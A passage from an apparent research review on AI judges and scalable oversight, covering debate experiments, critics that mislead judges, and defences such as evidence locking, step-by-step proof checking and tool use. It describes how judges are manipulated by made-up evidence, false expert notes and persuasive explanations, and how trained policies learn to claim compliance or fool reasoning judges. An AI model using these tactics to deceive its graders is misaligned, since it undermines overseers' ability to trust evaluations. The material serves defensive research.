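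When a judge repeats a critic's objection without tracing the program itself, the reader loses a second opinion. The judge's explanation looks like independent support for the critic but adds nothing to the critique. The objection may still be true, and some will see this as a sensible division of labour, because the judge may not need to trace a program that the critic has already traced.

The experiment shows that a second opinion can replace a judge's own checking. It doesn't show whether an attacker could cause this on purpose, because nobody tried to mislead the judge. The critic was told that it would succeed by assessing the answer correctly, whether it agreed or disagreed, and its comments were about the quality of the answer, unlike flattery or an author's label. Brown and colleagues' false expert note suggests that an attacker might be able to produce the same effect, since it led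 some judges to stop looking once they found apparent support for it.

Each figure for the code judges comes from a review of only 51 to 89 verdicts, so its margin of error is about 10 to 13 points. These samples are easily large enough to establish the drop for gpt-oss 20B, but not the smaller drop for Qwen3 4B, from 67% in consultancy to 53% in full debate. The researchers also chose the code problems based on the Qwen3.5 35B judge's results, taking about 20 from each combination of right or wrong answer and right or wrong verdict. This overrepresents problems that this judge got wrong, so the rates across all 976 problems could be quite different.

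A single reviewer model did the labelling, and no person checked a sample of its labels. Any bias in the reviewer could vary by format, because a transcript with a critic gives the judge more to quote, and the reviewer may mistake a quoted point for an unchecked one. Elasky and colleagues argue instead that the bias should affect all formats equally and so cancel out. The gpt-oss judge could also have checked answers in hidden reasoning that its provider didn't return, so the finding is better supported as a claim about what the judge wrote than about everything it computed.

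The labels can also hide differences between failures. One program printed 4 when its input was zero, but the right answer was 1. The critic pointed out that the program failed on zero, though it misstated the number printed. The gpt-oss judge then wrote a table of checks in which the program had a special rule for zero and printed 1. Someone who read only the table would think the judge had been careful, but no such rule existed. The judge accepted the program with a stated confidence of 99%. Elasky and colleagues present this as a typical case of summarising the critic instead of checking it. It looks more like invented support, since the judge made up a line of code to contradict the critic.

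Verification doesn't guarantee sound reasoning either. In another debate, the Qwen3.5 35B judge overruled a proposer and a critic who both correctly said that a program worked. The judge described a bug that an earlier line of the program prevents, then contradicted itself about what the program would print.

### People and weaker models judging debates

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested human judges and weaker AI judges on the same material. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement, in three turns of at most 100 words. One copy always had to defend a false statement, so these judges faced deliberate persuasion, unlike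 the judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiment.

The experiment had five versions and 507 participants in total. The table shows how often judges picked the true statement before and after reading the arguments. The models had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, one adviser arguing one side | 51% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
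| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o, debate | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B, debate | 72% | 48% |

The title is too strong. GPT-5.2's improvement was statistically significant, and the five proprietary models started so high that they had little room to improve. All five also finished well above humans.

The result for people is weaker than it looks. Their gain was statistically significant, but they started below 50%, so switching to random guesses would also have raised their accuracy. Their final accuracy corresponds to 53 correct answers from 92 people, and a group that size guessing at random would do at least that well about 9% of the time.

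Gemma's result is the clearest warning because reading the arguments reduced the model's accuracy from fairly good to no better than chance, and a developer might use a small, cheap model like this to judge many thousands of debates.

Carro and colleagues also instructed the judge models to start from a true or a false general belief about each topic. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more accurate when it started with the true belief (91% to 93%) and less accurate when it started with the false one (13% to 8%). Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy instead rose from 4% to 20% when it started with the false belief. The judges were told both to answer from the assigned belief and to revise it if the arguments were good enough, so some of these changes may reflect how a model handles conflicting instructions. The study measured the judges' choices and confidence, not the reasons they gave.

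An earlier experiment had more favourable results for models. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue both sides of claims about COVID-19, citing sources. People's accuracy rose from 63% to 70%. Model judges scored 70% with ordinary instructions and 79% when the researchers gave them a human profile that included beliefs about the disease. Both experiments suggest that debate helps people somewhat, but their results differ on how well it works for models. The models may also have known many of the answers from their training data, which would make them a poor stand-in for a judge facing a question it could not answer alone.

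### What a bad critique does to its reader

Rahman and colleagues' experiment also included sessions with a single adviser that argued for an assigned side. In the 140 sessions where the person started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49% of people still had the right answer at the end. In the 83 sessions where the person started with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, 75% had the right answer at the end. People followed good advice more readily than bad.

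Debate offered some protection. People with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 9% of debate sessions, compared with 23% of sessions with one adviser.

Models that revise their work in response to feedback have a similar weakness. In *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge*, Ming, Ke and colleagues (2025) had one model answer questions, another criticise the answers, and the first decide whether to change them. They told the answering model to assess the feedback critically and revise only where it was justified. The critic objected either to every answer or only to the correct ones.

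On a set of school science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 97% to 76% after feedback that objected to every answer without giving a reason. When the objections came with made-up evidence, it fell to 55%. The reasoning model o4-mini lost much less accuracy, dropping from 98% to 93% when no reason was given and to 95% with made-up evidence. Over several rounds of criticism, GPT-4o often switched back and forth between a right and a wrong answer.

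Critiques that cited real web pages did the most damage. They reduced most models' accuracy by more than 50%, though o4-mini again did better. This test overstates the danger for ordinary questions, because Ming and colleagues kept only questions for which a search reliably turned up support for a different answer. Some of those alternatives were partly right. One question was which product can use petroleum as a raw material, and the critic argued for aluminium cans because making aluminium uses a petroleum by-product, so a model had some reason to change its answer.

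These models are old now, and the study measured whether answers changed, not whether the models checked the critiques. But it shows how a false critique can do harm after the judge has finished. The answering model may replace a correct answer, and the final version will contain no sign that a better one existed.

A critique that leaves something out is harder to resist, because it gives the reader nothing to question. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people a picture of a social situation, a model's moral verdict on it, and the model's reasoning. Some of the reasoning was clean. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step or added a contradiction or an invented detail. Each person saw one example and said whether the reasoning contained an error.

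| Reasoning shown | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Clean | 16% |
| With a step missing | 39% |
| With a contradiction | 69% |
| With an invented detail | 66% |

When there was no error, 16% of people still reported one, so the missing step raised reports by only about 24 percentage points, less than half as much as a contradiction did. Some people may have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating. Six models given the same task also caught omissions least often, detecting 30–68% of them, compared with 70–94% of contradictions.

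On a seven-point scale, people who missed an error rated their trust in the model at 3.1 on average, almost the same as the 3.2 from people who had read clean reasoning. People who noticed an error averaged 2.0. People reported errors in 41% of confidently worded explanations, compared with 47% of neutral ones, but trusted both equally.

Park and colleagues studied moral reasoning about pictures, so it's uncertain how far their figures apply to critiques of code or research. A flaw omitted from a critique may be harder to notice than a gap in an argument. A gap can show up because the conclusion doesn't follow from the steps, but nothing in a list of flaws shows that one is missing.

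### When one critique is enough

Elasky and colleagues' results are still encouraging, because most of the benefit of debate came from the critic's first statement, and a single critique is much simpler than a full debate. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw the answer and one critique were wrong in 11.3%, 9.2% and 20.0% of cases, compared with 12.1%, 8.3% and 19.3% after the full debate. The two formats produced the same verdict 94–99% of the time. For the two Opus models, one critique cost $0.76 per puzzle, while a full debate cost $1.55.

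When the Qwen judges received two separately argued answers for the proposer's side instead of a critique, the larger judge didn't detectably improve and the smaller one got worse. So the benefit of a critique doesn't seem to come simply from more text or more computation.

How much critiques help a weaker judge depends partly on whether the judge can check the objection. Critics wrongly rejected a correct answer in 1–2% of cases on the puzzles and 3–11% on code. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false rule is hard to defend when several examples contradict it, while a false account of what a program does can look convincing to a judge that can't run the program. In one debate, a critic skipped a line that updates a counter and concluded that a correct program failed. When the proposer pointed out the skipped line, the critic repeated the mistake.

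The critic also has to assess the work without adopting the proposer's framing. When critics wrongly agreed with an answer, 85–100% of their reviews showed frame inheritance. Using the same model as critic and proposer may have made this more likely, but the experiment had no critic from another company for comparison.

Developers can test some of this in advance. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring whether the critic is more accurate than the judge on a small set of problems with known answers, and using debate only where the critic is more accurate. But scalable oversight is meant for work that nobody can easily grade. A critic and a judge that do well on contest problems may do badly on a research plan, which has no hidden tests to reveal the failure.

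Finally, the critic has to be honest. The first condition for a useful critique is that the critic is better than the judge, but that advantage could make a dishonest critic more dangerous. Ming and colleagues found some evidence of this when they had Qwen2.5 32B answer the school science questions. Its accuracy fell from 95% to 68% when a copy of itself criticised every answer with made-up evidence, and to 60% when the stronger GPT-4.1 did.

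## Which defences protect the reasoning

Researchers have tested most defences for AI judges by their effect on verdicts, so we should ask whether each one protects the verdict and whether anyone has shown that it protects the critique.

Simple instructions do poorly at protecting even the judge's verdict. Warning judges about persuasive explanations had almost no effect on average in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, and telling them to ignore persuasion worked against only some of the techniques Hwang and colleagues tried. An independent critic did better in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, but only when it was more accurate than the judge.

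### Writing down the evidence first

Proof-Before-Preference, the method proposed in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, separates collecting evidence from choosing a winner. The judge compares two summaries of a document in four steps:

1. It writes short notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Each note must quote or point to a passage in the document or the summaries. The judge may not give scores or pick a winner yet.
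2. The procedure locks the notes, so the judge can't edit them or add evidence.
3. The judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the locked notes.
4. The summary with the higher total wins, and the judge writes one sentence of justification that refers to the notes.

The researchers compared this with ordinary judging, where the judge gives a verdict and a brief explanation, and with a prompt that lists the same four criteria without locking any of them. They then padded one summary with redundant text or gave it a more confident tone. The ranges below cover five small judges.

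| | Ordinary judging | Criterion by criterion | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding: verdicts that moved towards the padded summary | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Padding: explanation drift | 0.14–0.18 | 0.22–0.28 | 0.08–0.11 |
| Padding: explanations that echoed the cue | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |
| Confidence: verdicts that moved towards the confident summary | 4–11 points | 8–14 points | 0–2 points |
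| Confidence: explanation drift | 0.13–0.18 | 0.22–0.28 | 0.08–0.11 |
| Confidence: explanations that echoed the cue | 48–67% | 50–70% | 18–26% |

Proof-Before-Preference did best on every measure, but much of its advantage probably comes from calling ties. When the judges saw no labels, it called 82–94% of pairs ties, compared with 71–84% for criterion-by-criterion judging and none for ordinary judging. Most of those ties were probably right, since human readers also judged more than 90% of a sample to be ties. But a judge that called every pair a tie would be unaffected by any cue and still be useless. The researchers didn't plant any serious errors, so the method still needs a test on pairs where one summary contains them.

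Only the results for explanations are relevant to the critique, and they are harder to interpret because the two methods ask for different kinds of explanation. Ordinary judging asks for two to four sentences, while Proof-Before-Preference asks for one sentence tied to fixed notes. Single sentences that mostly justify ties will resemble each other regardless of what the judge noticed. Lower drift therefore shows that the explanations were more uniform, but not that they named more flaws.

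In another test, the judges saw false labels first and then the correct ones. They changed 76–85% of their verdicts after the correction under ordinary judging, and 5–22% under Proof-Before-Preference. The labels' content may not explain these changes. Under ordinary judging, Mistral 7B always chose candidate 1 whichever way round the labels were, yet it changed 76% of its verdicts after the researchers corrected the labels. It may have treated the correction as a sign that its first answer was wrong.

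### Why a list of criteria can make things worse

Criterion-by-criterion judging did worse than ordinary judging under both style changes. One likely reason is that each criterion gives the cue another chance to earn an undeserved point. The judge can mistake padding for completeness, or a confident tone for accuracy or fluency. When two summaries are equally good, one extra point on any criterion decides the comparison. If a cue has a 10% chance of earning an undeserved point on each of four criteria, independently, it has a 34% chance of earning at least one (1 − 0.9⁴). The conciseness criterion should cancel the benefit of padding, but only if the judge applies it.

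The experiment isn't a clean test of this explanation. The published prompt lists the criteria but doesn't ask for separate notes or scores, and it asks the judge to give its verdict before explaining it.

More specific criteria can help. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave small judges detailed rubrics for comparing responses to safety-related requests. The largest judge's accuracy rose from 84% to 95%, but the smallest judge's fell from 48% to 44%. The safety rubrics described particular failures, such as refusing a harmless request, which leaves a judge less room to rely on a general impression of quality than a criterion like fluency does.

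### What locking cannot fix

Locking the evidence stops the judge from changing it to suit a verdict, but can't improve evidence that the judge chose badly at the start. The judge reads the manipulative content before writing its notes, so the content can affect what the judge quotes.

Suppose a summary of a company's accounts correctly reports rising sales but leaves out a large new debt. Its confident opening draws the judge's attention to sales, and the judge quotes those figures under both accuracy and completeness. Every quotation is genuine and every score follows from the notes, but the debt never enters the notes, and the lock prevents the judge from adding it later. Omissions like this are easy to miss because the summary contains nothing to quote, so the judge has to notice the debt in the accounts themselves.

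Quotations work better against unsupported claims. When Wang, Shi and colleagues regraded a policy that often just claimed to have met the rubric, for instance, its average score fell by roughly half.

The lock may also be weak, because the published prompt contains the summaries and their labels as well as the instruction to use only the notes. The judge could therefore still respond to a label while scoring. A stricter version would send only the notes to a separate model for scoring. That model would not see the label, but the label's effect on the notes would remain.

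### Checking one step at a time

Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, break up the work instead of the judge's notes. One model rewrites a solution as a starting list of known facts, followed by a series of small steps. Each step has a single type of justification: a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. Other models then check each step against this condition:

changes made by the step ⊆ changes that its justification supports

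Suppose a proof divides both sides of an equation by *x*, which is valid only if *x* isn't zero. Someone reading the whole proof might not notice that the author never established this. The step-by-step version must state and justify that *x* isn't zero before the division. Otherwise, the checker should reject the division.

Saldivar and Slivinski planted one error in each of 95 machine-generated proofs and arguments from 15 fields. They used GPT-5.5 with web search both to check the steps and to judge each proof as a whole.

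| Planted error | Found step by step | Found by judging the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 29 of 32 | 20 of 32 |
| Invented citation | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Arithmetic error | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Misapplied theorem | 13 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Total | 90 of 95 | 79 of 95 |

The whole difference between step-by-step checking and the overall judgment comes from hidden premises and invented citations, where the researchers' theory predicts an advantage. Step-by-step checking found 12 errors that the overall judgment missed and missed only one that the overall judgment found, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The published p-value of 0.0017 is one-sided, but the two-sided value is still only 0.003.

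This is better evidence about the critique than a change in scores would be, because rejecting a particular step shows the reader where to look. However, Saldivar and Slivinski don't say whether a judge had to name the planted error or only reject the proof. They also included 15 clean proofs in this test but don't report how many each method rejected. In a smaller test with six clean proofs, neither method wrongly rejected any in the end.

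The proofs contained errors but no persuasion. If a proof did contain flattery or claims of expert approval, rewriting it might remove them, since they don't justify any step. Nobody has tested this, and the model doing the rewriting would still read the flattery and claims.

This defence also depends on a correct starting list. If the rewriting model misreads "at most" as "at least", every later step can be valid and the answer still wrong. A separate judge compares the list with the problem, but Saldivar and Slivinski acknowledge that it can miss subtle misreadings.

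### Letting the judge run a check

A judge with tools can test some claims directly. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, trained ReVeR, a system of two small models. The first writes the criteria from the task alone, without seeing any response, which may reduce frame inheritance. The second judges each response. It runs Python to check what it can compute, such as whether the response meets a word limit, and judges the rest by reading.

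In one example, the task required a response to use the letter p at least 15 times. One response contained 16 and the other 13. ReVeR's judge counted the letters with a program and chose correctly in all six runs. A judge without tools chose wrongly in all six runs, and in one explanation it wrote that only the response with 13 met the requirement. In this single example, the program prevented a false reason as well as a wrong verdict.

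Liu and Wang also trained copies of the same policy on different judges, then tested them on 541 prompts with checkable instructions.

| Judge used in training | Responses that explicitly claimed compliance | Prompts on which the policy followed every instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 1 | 72.1% |
| Rubric-ARM, reads only | 56 | 63.4% |
| Rubric-RM, reads only | 1 | 75.0% |
| ReVeR, two versions | at most 2 | 76.0% |

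A claim of compliance can't change the number a program returns, so the tool is a plausible reason ReVeR avoided the problem. But the policy trained on Rubric-RM avoided it too, and Rubric-RM has no tools. The systems also differ in their criteria and in whether they judge responses singly or in pairs. Liu and Wang didn't measure how good the critiques were.

Giving a judge a tool isn't enough. An untrained model with the same interpreter averaged 57% accuracy at picking the preferred response, compared with 68–69% for the trained versions. Even a judge that runs the right check can ignore the result, as one of Brown and colleagues' judges did when it deferred to the false expert note. When a program can fully check a requirement, it would be safer to let the program decide and leave the judge to explain the result.

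### Whether explicit reasoning makes judges more robust

Many models can now reason at length before they answer, and studies disagree about whether this protects a judge. Jayarao and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence that it does, because they switched reasoning on and off in the same Qwen3 models. Reasoning raised accuracy by 10.5 points in the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters. They also made irrelevant changes to a sample of comparisons and recorded how often this judge kept its verdict.

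| Change | Verdict unchanged, no reasoning | Verdict unchanged, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the two responses | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Claim that most people prefer one response | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Name of a model or "human expert" | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Demographic identity | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Unrelated sentence about volunteer work | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Longer version of the worse response | 73.9% | 83.5% |

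Reasoning clearly made the judge steadier, but whether it helped the judge resist manipulation in particular is less clear. Without reasoning, the claim of majority support changed verdicts 2.6 percentage points more often than the sentence about volunteer work. With reasoning, the difference was 2.0 points, so reasoning barely reduced the majority claim's extra effect. The volunteer sentence is an imperfect control because it is flattering. The judge's verdicts could also vary by chance between runs, and Jayarao and colleagues don't report how often they changed when nothing else did.

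*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini were less susceptible to various biases than models without such reasoning. The length, order and attractive presentation of responses still strongly affected judges in general.

In other experiments, written reasoning did not reliably protect the judge. It tended to increase score inflation in a side experiment by Hwang and colleagues. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, plausible explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers when the judges reasoned first. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that policies learned to fool their reasoning judges.

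Part of the disagreement comes from different kinds of reasoning. Hwang and colleagues prompted an ordinary model to explain its grading, while Jayarao and colleagues used models trained to reason. The attacks also differ in what they give the judge. A claim about majority opinion gives no reason why an answer is right, so it offers little to a judge that works through the problem. A plausible explanation supplies the steps, and a reasoning judge may follow them instead of working out its own. In training, the policy learns to keep producing whatever text gets past the judge's reasoning.

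It also matters whether the reasoning is the judge's own or part of the work being graded. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), the judges read the reasoning of the model they were grading. Weak judges often accepted wrong answers that came with fluent reasoning. Strong judges made some use of the reasoning as evidence, but reasoning that looked high-quality could still mislead them. Letting a judge reason for longer may therefore help in cases where showing it more of the graded model's reasoning does harm.

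Reasoning probably helps a capable judge ignore simple labels, especially when the judge can work out the answer itself, but it seems to be a poor defence against a convincing argument for a wrong answer. The evidence for both claims comes from verdicts and ratings, so it doesn't show whether reasoning judges name more of the flaws when someone tries to mislead them.

### What the defences cost

A judge that requires more evidence will often decline to decide. Saldivar and Slivinski ran their full system on 185 expert-level exam questions. It approved 105 answers, 96 of which matched the answer key, and declined to approve the other 80. Someone would have to review those 80, even though the original answer was correct in 58 of them.

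For ordinary grading, this caution brought no clear gain in accuracy. In Saldivar and Slivinski's test, Claude Opus judged each answer as a whole, and 97 of the 105 answers it rated highest were correct. Combining the two methods was more accurate, with 74 of the 77 answers that both approved being correct, but it left more than half of the answers undecided.

The defences vary widely in how much extra computation they need. Jayarao and colleagues' largest judge used about 1.8 times as much computation when it reasoned as when it answered directly. Judging each response five times raised the average accuracy of the better version of ReVeR from 69.1% to 73.8%, but took roughly five times as much computation for judging. Step-by-step checking needs a separate judgment for every step as well as the rewriting. *Faithful or Fabricated?* predicts that the overhead of Proof-Before-Preference will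 be modest but doesn't measure it.

False alarms are easier to overlook because flaw recall doesn't measure them. The more steps a judge checks, the more chances it has to raise one. If it wrongly rejects 3% of sound steps, it will reject about 26% of sound ten-step proofs (1 − 0.97¹⁰). If one proof in ten contains an error and the judge catches 95% of those, only about 29% of its rejections will be correct. Saldivar and Slivinski's system filters out pedantic objections, but they note that the filter can also remove a real one.

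### A test protocol for the verdict and the critique

None of the experiments on these defences combined planted flaws with manipulative content and then checked what the critique said. A team could do this with its own judge:

1. **Prepare the work.** Collect 60 pieces of the kind the judge will grade, and have experts confirm that they are sound. Make a second copy of each with three serious errors planted in it. For each error, write down what a critique must say to count as naming it.
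2. **Make three versions of every copy.** Leave one unchanged, add manipulative content to another, and add neutral text of the same length to the third. The neutral text is necessary because almost any edit can change a critique. Include some manipulative content that nobody used while designing the defence.
3. **Run the judge five times on each version.** Use fresh sessions and the same settings as in normal use. This gives 1,800 critiques, and twice as many if the team compares the judge with and without a defence.
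4. **Match the critiques to the list of errors.** People should do this without knowing which version the judge saw. A model can do most of the matching if people check a random sample from every version.
5. **Calculate flaw recall and precision.** For precision, give credit for valid criticisms of flaws that nobody planted. Count the false criticisms of sound copies separately.
6. **Record the verdicts.** Report the rejection rates for flawed and sound copies separately, so that readers can calculate *d′* and *c*. Report abstentions as their own category.
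7. **Compare explanation drift with ordinary variation.** Two critiques of exactly the same text will also differ, so subtract that difference:

excess drift = *D*(*U*, *M*) − ½[*D*(*U*, *U*) + *D*(*M*, *M*)]

*D*(*U*, *M*) is the average drift between critiques of the unchanged and manipulated versions. *D*(*U*, *U*) and *D*(*M*, *M*) are the average drifts between critiques from separate runs on the same version. Five runs per version give 25 pairs for the first average and 10 for each of the others. The team should repeat the calculation with the neutral text in place of the manipulative content.

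The margin of error depends mainly on the number of works, because five runs on the same work are not independent tests. If the change in recall has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points across works, 60 works give a margin of about 10 points either way.

These invented results show how the measures can disagree:

| | Unchanged | Neutral text | Manipulative content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw recall | 80% | 79% | 60% |
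| Precision | 85% | 85% | 86% |
| Flawed copies rejected | 99% | 99% | 94% |
| Sound copies rejected | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Excess drift | – | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Because of the manipulative content, the critique omitted about a quarter of the errors it would otherwise have included. The verdicts changed much less. Drift hardly reflected the damage either, since a critique with one sentence missing can look much like the original.

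With Proof-Before-Preference, the team should also compare the locked notes with the final critique. If an error is missing from the notes, the judge missed it while gathering evidence, but if the error is in the notes and not in the critique, the judge left it out later. A defence that brought rejections of flawed copies back to 99% but left recall at 60% would have protected only the verdict.
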